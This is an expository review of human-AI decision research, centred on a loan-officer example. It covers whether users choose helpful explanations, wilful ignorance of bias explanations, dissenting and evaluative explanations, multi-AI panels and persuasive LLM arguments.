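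Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Kölmel and colleagues'. About 175 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is roughly half a point on their ten-point test. With four groups, the shared task would need 700 people and the different roles another 700.

If the explorers beat their paired viewers in both halves, people learn by testing their own ideas. If they beat them only when participants have different roles, control helps by matching explanations to people's questions. If the viewers do just as well throughout, designers could give everyone the same information without asking them to operate the controls.

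## Whether users choose the explanations that help them

The argument for letting users choose depends on people picking the explanation that helps them most. A loan officer with a "why?" button and a menu of explanation types might skip the explanations, avoid those that could contain something unwelcome, or prefer a type they make worse decisions with. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, a reminder to press the button won't help someone who presses it and then picks the wrong type.

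### Skipping the explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants recorded their own choice before they saw an AI's suggestion and explanation, and they often did not read the explanation in detail. The researchers suspect that people treat explanations like the sources a language model lists with its answer, noticing that they are there but paying little attention to their content. Miller sees a similar risk for the evidence that evaluative AI offers on request.

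Skipping an explanation can be reasonable. A loan officer who expects a refusal and sees one, for example, saves time by moving on. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) described various outputs of an automatic text classifier to people and asked which explanation they would want. When the output matched their expectations, most wanted none, and the others wanted to know which features of the input had led to it.

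The habit of asking for an explanation when surprised fails when the officer and the model make the same mistake. In application 8 in the table of ten cases, both refused someone who should have been approved. The officer was not surprised, so they probably would not have pressed a "why?" button.

People disagreed more about which explanation they wanted after an unexpected output, and their answers depended on how the researchers asked. Those who answered in their own words slightly preferred an explanation of how the system's internal workings had produced the output. Those who picked from a list agreed less with each other. A menu of explanations is also a list, so users may pick something other than what they would have asked for.

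### Avoiding an unwelcome answer

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied people who had a financial reason not to look at the AI's explanations. Acting as loan officers for a private US lender, they decided on real $10,000 loans to unemployed borrowers. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 online participants reviewed pairs of applications with details such as income, family size, race and gender. In each pair, the AI estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow the AI's advice on which loan to fund, or override it and approve both.

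In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants asked for the AI's prediction when they had the choice, but only about 45% asked for the explanation.

Chan also varied how participants earned their bonus. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, one group received a fixed $0.50, while the other could earn $1, depending on repayment. People whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The gap was clearest when they had read that the explanation might involve race and gender.

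Participants paid for results might have skipped the explanations simply to save time, since they had less use for background reading. To test this, Chan gave some participants applications without race or gender. According to Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the borrowers in this version differed instead in whether their phone number was odd or even. There, the difference in avoidance between the two pay groups almost vanished. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. If participants had only wanted to save time, they would have skipped the explanations just as often in these versions.

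Looking at the explanations would have made the decision harder. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6% relative increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Someone who is paid when borrowers repay loses money, on average, by approving a borrower with a 90% risk of default. Without the explanation, they can follow the profitable advice and assume it is based only on finances. Chan describes this behaviour as consistent with wilful ignorance.

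Other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. Chan let participants pay one cent for every dollar they took from another participant's bonus. They took an average of 13.3% of earnings from people whose pay depended on repayment and who had accepted biased recommendations. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part.

The participants were online workers playing a role for a dollar at most. A real loan officer has more money at stake, which might increase avoidance, but may also have to answer to an auditor, which might reduce it. Still, the experiment shows that how users are paid can affect whether they want an explanation. An officer paid for repayment has a reason not to ask whether the model discriminates, although supporters of user control expect officers to ask the questions that suit their job. A refused applicant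 would want to know, but the officer decides whether to request the explanation.

A menu would also let the officer avoid information more subtly, by opening only explanations that seem relevant or familiar. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants favoured explanations that fit what they already believed. Those who judged explanations of loan decisions often cited employment or income, with comments such as "income matters." Some participants, five of them in the loan task, dismissed every demographic feature as useless or irrelevant to the AI's decision. They may have meant that gender and age ought not to matter, but if they hid these features, they could not see whether the model uses them.

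### Undervaluing an explanation

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict. Participants had to predict whether one past applicant had repaid a loan, and a correct prediction could earn them a bonus. The plan, Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, has these steps:

1. The participant learns that the AI gave the applicant a high risk of default.
2. The participant bids for an explanation, a single line that names the main feature behind this label.
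3. The participant reads a private note. The applicant had a two-year gap in employment because of an accredited training programme, and had not been dismissed.
4. The participant bids again.

Chan used a standard procedure to encourage honest bids. People state the most they would pay, the computer draws a price at random, and they buy at that price if it is no higher than their bid. The bid affects whether they buy but not the price, so they gain nothing by overstating or understating the most they would pay.

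The note makes the explanation more useful, because the participant can learn only from the explanation whether the gap led to the high-risk label. The AI had learnt from data in which a gap usually meant dismissal, so if the gap led to the label, the label is probably wrong for this applicant. Otherwise, the note gives no reason to doubt the label.

Suppose the gap is the main feature in half of such cases. Suppose also that 80% of applicants labeled high-risk default, except that only 20% do when the label rests on a gap that turns out to be harmless.

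| | Chance of default if the gap drove the label | Chance of default if something else did | Correct predictions without the explanation | Correct predictions with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After the note | 20% | 80% | 50% | 80% |

Before the note, the participant would predict default whatever the explanation showed, so curiosity would be the only reason to buy the explanation. After the note, the explanation raises the chance of a correct prediction by 30 percentage points, so it is worth 30 cents for every dollar of bonus.

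Bids should therefore have risen after the note, but they fell by 25.6%. Chan attributes this to a failure of contingent reasoning, the ability to work out in advance what one would do in each possible case. Participants may have felt that the note had settled the question of the gap, and overlooked that they still didn't know whether the AI had relied on it.

Wilful ignorance can't easily explain the drop. The explanation named one feature of a loan that was already over, so no borrower stood to gain or lose, and it could only help the participant earn the bonus. Chan also gave some participants a short tutorial on the two cases, where the explanation names the gap and where it names something else. The tutorial added no facts about the applicant, yet their bids rose by 23.7% after the note. People who preferred not to know would have had no reason to bid more once they saw what they could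 learn from the explanation.

Everyone bid without the note first, so some of the drop may reflect fading curiosity. But the groups with the tutorial bid in the same order, and their bids went up. Teaching participants the uses of an explanation may also have made them feel they ought to want one, in which case the rise overstates how much their reasoning improved.

People who see an AI's reasons may still fail to combine them with what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants decided alone and then saw AI advice with no, brief or extensive reasoning. In some rounds they had information of their own, a measure of personality fit. Seeing the reasoning made them trust the AI more and use their own knowledge less.

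Xuan and colleagues found that readers rarely noticed what an explanation lacked. Chan's participants didn't realise what an unseen explanation could add. An interface could help by offering a relevant explanation when a user enters a fact that the model lacks. For example, if an officer records that the refused applicant missed two payments while in hospital, the system could offer to show how much the late payments counted.

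### Preferring what helps less

People who look at explanations willingly may still prefer less helpful ones. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed this early and clearly in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in 24 photographed plates of food. A simulated AI advised them and was right 75% of the time.

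The AI explained its advice in two ways. Deductive explanations listed the ingredients it had recognised, so the reader could apply general knowledge, such as that nuts are fatty. Inductive explanations showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar, and the reader had to work out what they had in common. Each of 65 people saw 12 photographs with one kind of explanation and 12 with the other, then said which AI they preferred.

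| | Ingredient list (deductive) | Similar plates (inductive) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

When the AI was right, the difference was not significant. When it was wrong, people did 15 percentage points better with the similar plates, perhaps because a mismatch is easy to see. In one photograph, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. But participants trusted the AI more with ingredient lists and found it more helpful. The researchers repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

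The harm from preferring the wrong explanation depends on how often the AI errs. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists. If the lists' three-point advantage when the AI is right is real, they would give higher overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. But people review an AI's advice mainly to catch its mistakes, and similar plates were better for that.

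Preferences also changed with the task. In a companion experiment, 183 people had to predict what the AI would decide, which is close to how many studies measure understanding. They scored 64% with either kind of explanation, but 62% of them preferred the AI with similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that effort explains the reversal. People who had to predict the AI's answer could not avoid studying the explanations, and they liked the less demanding kind. People who made their own decisions could accept the AI's advice when the ingredient list looked hard to work through. They may also have thought that an AI with such a list must be competent.

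The researchers did not test this account directly, but a small study fits it. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task while thinking aloud, which probably made them engage with the explanations. Eight preferred the similar plates.

These averages don't show that individuals chose badly. Most people preferred lists and the group caught more errors with similar plates, but the paper does not report whether those who preferred lists did worse with them. Each person saw only about three AI errors with each kind of explanation, too few to tell which kind suited that person.

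### Balancing preference and performance

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), Silva, Schrum and colleagues looked more closely at individuals, then built a system that tracks each person's preferences and performance. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a grid-shaped city. At each junction, an AI suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a map of the important parts of the scene, or a decision tree.

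About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The explanations for these contained an irrelevant feature, such as the weather, which participants had learnt beforehand to recognise as a sign of a wrong suggestion. A wrong turn led to a blocked road or a longer route.

In the first study, 30 people each did nine drives and saw one kind of explanation per drive. They liked sentences best, then maps, then trees. They also followed wrong advice less often with sentences than with maps, so the group's favourite was a good choice. Trees took longer to read, but people were less likely to make several mistakes in a row when using them.

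An individual's favourite explanation, however, was a poor guide to performance. People who liked maps best, for example, did not do best with maps. The researchers split 30 participants into three groups by preference, so they could easily have missed a weak link between preference and performance.

In the second study, the system chose the explanation at each junction. It did so in five steps:

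1. It counts, for each kind of explanation, how often the person asked for more of it and how often they declined. It also counts the right and wrong turns they made with it.
2. It turns each set of counts into scores. The score for one kind is −(negative responses × all responses ÷ positive responses), divided by the number of kinds with at least one negative response. For turns, a wrong turn is a negative response.
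3. It converts each set of three scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using the softmax function. This raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum for all three.
4. A neural network predicts which way the person will turn. If it expects the correct turn, the weight on preference, λ, is the probability that the network gives to that turn. If it expects a wrong turn, λ is 1 minus the probability of that turn.
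5. It draws the next explanation at random from a mixture, in which the probability of each kind is λ × (its preference probability) + (1 − λ) × (its performance probability).

Suppose a driver has seen each kind of explanation ten times. The driver declined further sentences twice, maps once and trees five times. They took one wrong turn with sentences, four with maps and two with trees. The preference score for sentences is −(2 × 10 ÷ 8) ÷ 3 = −0.83. The table gives the resulting probabilities, rounded. In the last two columns, the network's confidence in its prediction is 90%.

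| | Preference | Performance | Mixture if the network expects the correct turn (λ = 0.9) | Mixture if it expects a wrong turn (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 37% | 56% | 39% | 54% |
| Map | 59% | 9% | 54% | 14% |
| Tree | 3% | 35% | 6% | 32% |

This driver mostly gets the maps they like when they seem to know the way. When they are likely to make a mistake, they rarely get maps, and they get even the unpopular trees about a third of the time.

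Each of 60 people tried this balanced method and one of four alternatives, so each comparison had about 15 people if the groups were equal. With the balanced method, people accepted wrong advice less often and took more direct routes than with a system that followed preferences alone. They also accepted wrong advice less often than when explanations were chosen at random, and felt that the balanced method suited their preferences better.

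The gain seems to come from tracking performance. People's sense of how well their preferences were met did not differ significantly between the balanced method and a system that considered only performance. The balanced method also did not differ significantly from always showing sentences, the group's favourite in the first study. Silva and colleagues conclude that it is no worse than the best single kind of explanation, but groups this small could have missed a real difference. The method's practical advantage is that designers don't need to find the best kind beforehand.

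The system that followed preferences alone received more positive feedback during the drives, but seemed to receive lower ratings afterwards. People who received explanations they had declined didn't feel ignored, as long as they were making progress. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared useful explanations with ones that only looked like explanations, and similarly found that users' satisfaction followed their own performance more closely than the quality of the explanation.

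People's ratings may therefore become a better guide to which explanations help them once they can see how well they are doing. Drivers found out within seconds, when they hit a roadblock. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and usually never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Silva and colleagues' system must also know the correct turn to count mistakes and set λ. A lender could use it to train officers on past loans with known outcomes, but not for new applications.

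### Preferences that depend on the situation

The kind of explanation people prefer can depend on the decision being explained, so a system may not be able to learn their preferences once and keep to them. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), people preferred a ranking of important features to a counterfactual when a loan was approved. This makes sense, since advice on how to change a decision is of little use to someone who has the loan. For refusals, there was no significant difference in preference among the three formats tested.

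Many people offered two explanation formats want both. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, 2023) tested an app that gives advice on managing chronic pain. The 262 participants first saw either a text or a visual explanation of the advice, and later a combination of the two. Of those who started with text, 73.7% preferred the combination, as did 83.7% of those who started with visuals. Participants found the text informative but hard to scan, and the visuals easy to scan but short on detail.

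The combination scored higher than either format alone on usefulness, but not on trust, transparency, persuasiveness or satisfaction. People who enjoy thinking hard trusted the combination slightly less than the single format, but most of them still preferred it. Everyone saw the combination second, so some of the preference may come from novelty or practice. The study did not test whether the combination helped people understand the advice. Szymanski and colleagues cite their earlier finding that lay users preferred explanations that they did worse with, without realizing it.

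### Why preference still matters

An explanation that people never read can't help them, and Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether users pay attention to an AI's explanations. They want such ratings to complement measures of performance. Suppose one explanation helps officers catch 15 more errors in every 100 when they read it, but only half of them do. A more popular one helps them catch ten more, and 90% read it. On average, officers would catch nine more errors in every 100 with the popular explanation and 7.5 more with the other.

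This reply is weaker against the food experiment than it seems, because participants could ignore the explanations, so the 15-point advantage of similar plates already includes the effect of any who did. But the session lasted about ten minutes, and people might abandon an explanation they dislike after a month.

Paying attention to an explanation doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations of an AI's scheduling advice, and eye tracking showed that they looked at them. But the explanations didn't change how much advice participants accepted or how confident they were. Participants looked less at the shift plan itself, so reading the explanations seems to have replaced some of their own checking.

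To find out whether individuals choose well, researchers could ask everyone which explanation they would pick, assign the explanations at random, and compare how people do with and without the one they wanted. The food experiment's averages fit two very different answers. The table illustrates each with made-up shares of AI errors caught.

| | With similar plates | With ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
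| **If people choose badly** | | |
| Those who prefer similar plates | 60% | 45% |
| Those who prefer the list | 65% | 50% |
| **If people choose well** | | |
| Those who prefer similar plates | 85% | 36% |
| Those who prefer the list | 50% | 55% |

With 37% of people preferring similar plates, both halves of the table average 63% for similar plates and 48% for lists, as in the experiment. Giving everyone similar plates would beat free choice in the top half, but free choice would be better in the bottom half. The top half is more plausible, because the bottom half requires a gain as large as 49 points among the minority who prefer similar plates, but only individual results can rule out the bottom half.

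The test would need many more than three AI errors per person, and another group whose members received the explanations they chose, in case choosing makes people more attentive. It should also run for several weeks and let people skip explanations, to show whether they stop reading the ones they dislike. Half of the participants could be paid according to repayment, as in Chan's experiment, because people who can recognise a helpful explanation may still have reasons to avoid it.

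## Whether seeing opposing explanations reduces overreliance

A loan officer who sees arguments for approving a loan alongside the model's reasons for refusing it will probably follow the model less often. That lowers overreliance but may also raise underreliance, where the officer rejects correct advice. It therefore matters whether the officer gets better at telling right advice from wrong or just trusts the model less.

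### The hotel-review experiment

Reingold and colleagues asked 178 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes, which crowdworkers had written after seeing only a hotel's name and website. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews and saw the same 20 predictions from a linear model, which was wrong on eight of them. The researchers warned participants that the AI could be wrong and gave them tips for spotting fakes. Four groups of about 45 people saw different things beside the prediction:

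- One group saw no explanation.
- Another saw a supporting explanation, which highlighted the words that had pushed the model towards its answer.
- A third saw the model's evidence for both answers, with words that suggested a real review in orange and words that suggested a fake in blue.
- The last group saw the supporting explanation, a line saying that another model predicted the opposite, and the words behind that second prediction.

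People who saw the dissenting explanation followed wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw only the supporting one (p < 0.001) and people who saw one model's evidence for both answers (p = 0.009). Having more to read or seeing evidence on both sides therefore can't fully explain the result.

However, no group was told that a second model disagreed without also seeing that model's reasons, so simply being told of the disagreement may account for most of the effect. Trust in the AI was lowest in the group that saw the disagreement, and many of its members wrote that they distrusted the suggestions. A few said they had followed whichever model had more words highlighted.

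Accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups. If overreliance falls and accuracy stays the same, underreliance must have risen. For example, if people reject wrong predictions 15 percentage points more often, they gain 1.2 right answers over the eight reviews with wrong predictions. For accuracy to stay level, they must lose 1.2 right answers on the other 12 reviews by rejecting right predictions ten points more often. Reingold and colleagues nevertheless take the similar accuracy as a sign that people had not merely become more likely to reject right predictions.

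A fifth group of 45 people, recruited later, judged the reviews without any AI and got 61% right, about the same as everyone else. Their answers matched the model's only slightly more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.115 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), compared with 0.34 for people who saw a supporting explanation. People who saw the dissenting explanation agreed with the model about as little as this group did, so the second model seems to have roughly cancelled the influence of the first.

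### Why the choice of reviews matters

Returning people to their own judgement doesn't lower their accuracy if the AI is no better than they are, and this was true of the reviews the researchers chose. They drew the 20 reviews from the 32 on which the two models disagreed, and balanced them so that the main model was wrong on 40%. Across all the test reviews, it was wrong on only 13%. People are right on at most 62% of reviews on their own, so someone who ignored the model on the full test set would score about 25 points lower than the model.

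The table applies the made-up changes above (15 points less overreliance, ten points more underreliance) to both error rates.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Model wrong on 40% of reviews | Model wrong on 13% of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| From rejecting more wrong predictions | +6 | +2 |
| From rejecting more right predictions | −6 | −9 |
| Total | 0 | −7 |

The same behaviour that did no harm in the experiment could thus make decisions worse in ordinary use. A lender could limit the harm by showing a dissenting explanation only when two normally trained models disagree, which happened on one hotel review in ten. If it retrained a model to produce a dissenting explanation for every applicant, the harm could affect every decision.

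The researchers say that one task can't support general claims, and they recommend repeating the experiment with a stronger model. Experiments on fact-checking fit their main result. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), which had 80 crowdworkers check claims, reading a language model's explanations of why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced overreliance compared with reading one explanation. But people who read both explanations did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine.

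*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more encouraging results. People judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either one AI adviser or two arguing opposite sides. Those who heard both sides were more accurate, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a single adviser argued against what they already thought.

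### Two tests of evaluative AI

Miller's evaluative AI gives evidence for and against each possible answer and recommends none of them. Two experiments have compared it with ordinary recommendations and found different results.

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The model was wrong about six of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third, the evaluative group, could use a dropdown menu to see the evidence for each of the three price ranges. Bar charts showed how strongly each feature of the house counted for or against a price range.

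People divided 100 points among the price ranges according to how likely they thought each one was. The researchers graded these answers with the Brier score, on which lower is better and confident mistakes add the most.

| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence for every price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
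| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The evaluative group had the best scores and took no longer. It agreed with right predictions over 20 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with eight points for people who saw a recommendation and five for people whose recommendation was hidden. The group was therefore better at telling good predictions from bad ones, not just more sceptical, although underreliance rose from 18% to 24%.

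Participants did not feel more in control than people who received a recommendation, although Miller argues for the design partly because it gives people control. The two groups also did not differ significantly in preference, trust or mental demand.

In the second experiment of *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 details about each individual, such as age, education and sick days. Those in the evaluative group could press one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against.

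| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. The evaluative group had the worst average, but the differences among the five groups were not significant (p = 0.154). With small groups and only four estimates per person, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the averages and their spread suggest that any advantage of evaluative AI over a recommendation with evidence was at most 0.01. That is less than half the gain in the house-price experiment, though the two scores aren't on quite the same scale.

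| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | three price ranges | above or below the median |
| Details per case | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| Model's error rate | 50% | about 25% |
| Form of the evidence | bar charts | bar charts and text |
| How the evidence appeared | one price range visible at first, the others through a menu | only after pressing a button |

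The model's error rate could account for much of the disagreement. In the house-price experiment, the evaluative interface cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 points and with right predictions by about seven. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, the gain and the loss would balance at an error rate of about 24%, since 0.24 × 21 and 0.76 × 7 are both about 5. The income model was wrong in about 25% of cases, so one would expect hardly any net benefit. This comparison is rough because Kornowicz didn't measure reliance directly and because, with three price ranges, people who reject a wrong answer can still pick another wrong one.

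The form of the evidence is a less likely cause. In a pretest, Kornowicz found that people struggled with bar charts like those in the house-price experiment, and so added written descriptions, which should have made the evidence easier to use.

Having to request the evidence may have mattered more. People who saw it automatically scored 0.185, while those who had to press buttons to see it scored 0.230, but this comparison is only suggestive because the overall test was not significant. Most people with buttons did look at the evidence, but it didn't help them. Of these 91 people, 57 opened both sides for all four individuals, usually within seconds of each other, although Kornowicz describes engagement as limited.

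How much people use evidence on request also depends on how it is provided. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research, with two source documents a click away. They named these documents as their most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right or gave an explanation. Warren and colleagues report that people opened linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time in a question-answering experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Those links took people out of the task, whereas the documents in the 2026 study opened inside it.

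A document can also settle whether a claim is true, but a bar showing that someone's sick days count slightly against a prediction of high income can't settle much, and the reader can't check it.

Evidence for every answer is only as reliable as the model that produces it. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, all the evidence for a medium price was positive, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone in a follow-up group who saw this evidence chose medium, but the true price was high.

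### When several AIs agree or disagree

A dissenting model gives people a second adviser, and a lender could add more. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Each participant made 50 predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered before and after reading the advice and its explanations.

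People answered more accurately with three AIs than with one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but the difference was not significant in the reoffending task. Five AIs were no better than one in any task. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer, or to the majority answer of the five AIs, after disagreeing with it. The last row gives the probability that this answer is right if the AIs make mistakes independently.

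| | One AI | Five AIs, all agree | Five AIs, 4 to 1 | Five AIs, 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| Probability that the advice is right | 70% | 99% | 93% | 70% |

One dissenting AI made people significantly less likely to switch in the reoffending and dating tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba see this as relief from pressure to conform, and some participants wrote that a majority of AIs made them feel they had to go along. But following a large majority is also sensible. If the AIs make mistakes independently, a four-to-one majority is right far more often than a single AI, yet in two of the tasks people followed such a majority about as rarely as they followed a single AI.

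A three-to-two split is as informative as one AI, because the two dissenters cancel out two of the majority. But people followed such a majority much less often than they followed one AI. Their final answers were no more accurate than their first, and they often felt less confident. In practice, models trained on the same data share mistakes, so the probabilities in the last row are too high for large majorities. The researchers also didn't assign the splits at random, and the cases on which the AIs disagreed were probably harder.

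On panels of three AIs, a dissenting AI made people less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. In the income task, people who were right at first kept their answer against a wrong majority 60% of the time when one AI dissented, compared with 21% when all three agreed. But people who were wrong at first switched to a right majority 46% of the time when one AI dissented, compared with 90% when all three agreed.

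A panel also gives its operator a new way to steer people. Tsuchiya and Baba point out that someone who controls all the AIs can add enough of them to create a majority. A lender that wanted officers to refuse more applicants could build the panel from models that tend to refuse.

### Arguments that move people either way

Language models can write a plausible argument for almost anything, including a wrong answer. For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of answers to commonsense questions, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for the right answer, "bedroom", was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the argument against it was that many people share one.

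Each person rated a single answer to a question, shown with an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both. The ratings without arguments come from an earlier study.

| Average rating | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, right answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General knowledge, right answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
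| General knowledge, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

When readers saw arguments both for and against an answer, their ratings of right answers fell by more than half a point, while ratings of wrong answers barely changed. The gap between the two shrank from 1.77 to 0.97 points for social situations, and from 1.94 to 1.46 for general knowledge. Even an argument in favour lowered the ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers infer that it is merely plausible.

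These people were not choosing between answers, and the right answer still had the higher average. But they knew the subject well, and the arguments contained no new facts about the question. The researchers worry that the effect could be stronger in technical fields, where readers have less knowledge with which to judge a fluent argument.

### False balance

False balance occurs when a weak case looks as good as a strong one because the two appear side by side. The shrinking gap in these ratings suggests how that could happen, though the experiment did not test it directly. In the hotel-review experiment, both models' reasons appeared as highlighted words in the same format, and nothing in the highlights showed that one model was clearly more accurate overall.

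A lender could show its loan officers how often each side has been right. Suppose that in 50 past cases where its two models disagreed, the model that refused the applicant was right 45 times. An officer who follows each model half the time will be right in about half of these cases. An officer who knows this record can start from odds of 9 to 1 in favour of refusing. If the officer then learns something about the applicant that is four times as common among people who repay as among people who default, the odds fall to 9 to 4, and refusing would still be right 69% of the time.

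The record also shows that dissent should rarely change a decision. To overrule the stronger model, the officer needs information that is more than nine times as common among people who repay as among people who default. Without it, they do best to follow that model every time.

Le and colleagues came closest to testing this remedy, because their charts used bars to show the strength of each piece of evidence. Some participants noticed when two price ranges had almost equal support and then looked more closely at the house itself. But no group saw the same evidence without the strengths, so the experiment didn't isolate their effect. The strengths didn't help with the house whose evidence was strongest for the wrong price, because showing strength corrects false balance only if the strengths are right.

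Another remedy is to show the opposing case only to people who need it. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, both with an AI's help. After each decision, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors who had first disagreed with the AI accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

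The researchers therefore showed reasons against the AI's answer when people's trust in the AI was high and reasons for it when their trust was low. This reduced overreliance and underreliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. But people had to report their trust each time, since the researchers could not estimate it well enough from behaviour alone. The system also relied on immediate feedback, which a lender can't give on new applications.

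### Separating better judgement from lower trust

A more conclusive experiment would use past loans with known outcomes and ask loan officers to judge, say, 60 applicants each. It would need to vary what officers see one step at a time:

1. Nothing from an AI.
2. A model's prediction and explanation.
3. The same, plus a line saying that a second model disagrees.
4. The same, plus the second model's explanation.
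5. The same, plus how often each model was right when they disagreed in the past.
6. Everything in step 5, but with the second model's explanation and the record behind a button.

If steps 3 and 4 had the same effect, telling people about a disagreement would be enough, and showing them the dissenting explanation would add nothing. An improvement from step 4 to step 5 would mean that false balance had been misleading people. Comparing steps 5 and 6 would show what is lost when people have to ask.

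Half of the officers should work with a model that is wrong on 40% of applicants, the error rate in the hotel-review experiment, and the other half with one that is wrong on about 13%. Better judgement should help in both halves, while lower trust would help, at most, with the worse model. Researchers should report how often officers follow the model's advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

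Many of the applicants should be people the two models agree about. Officers who get used to seeing the models disagree may take agreement as proof that the advice is right, even though both models can be wrong. The hotel-review experiment couldn't measure this effect because its two models disagreed on every review that people saw.

Simulated participants would be cheaper than loan officers but could lead to the wrong conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes tests with the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. After a debate, judges that started with a well-founded belief were up to 7.6 percentage points more accurate, while those that started with a mistaken one were up to 9.1 points less accurate.

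## Choosing and comparing lines of reasoning from language models

The lender's points formula gives the refused applicant the same score every time. A language model reading the same application is less predictable. One run might refuse because of the debt and the late payments, while another might approve because the late payments may reflect one bad month.

A language model's responses to the same prompt differ from run to run because it writes one word or part of a word at a time, usually drawing each at random from the likely options. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. A single early word, such as "however", can lead the rest of the text to a different conclusion.

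The model will also argue for whichever answer the user names. Kim and colleagues used this to prepare their experiment with 308 people. For each of 12 factual questions, they asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph in both cases, much like its replies when they asked the question without naming an answer.

An interface can therefore get a second line of reasoning in three ways, and each reveals something different.

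| How the second text comes about | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a case for the other answer | How good a case the model can write, but not whether its own answer was in doubt |
| The interface asks the same question again | Whether the answer depends on chance |
| The user edits the reasoning and the model continues from there | What the model concludes from the user's premises |

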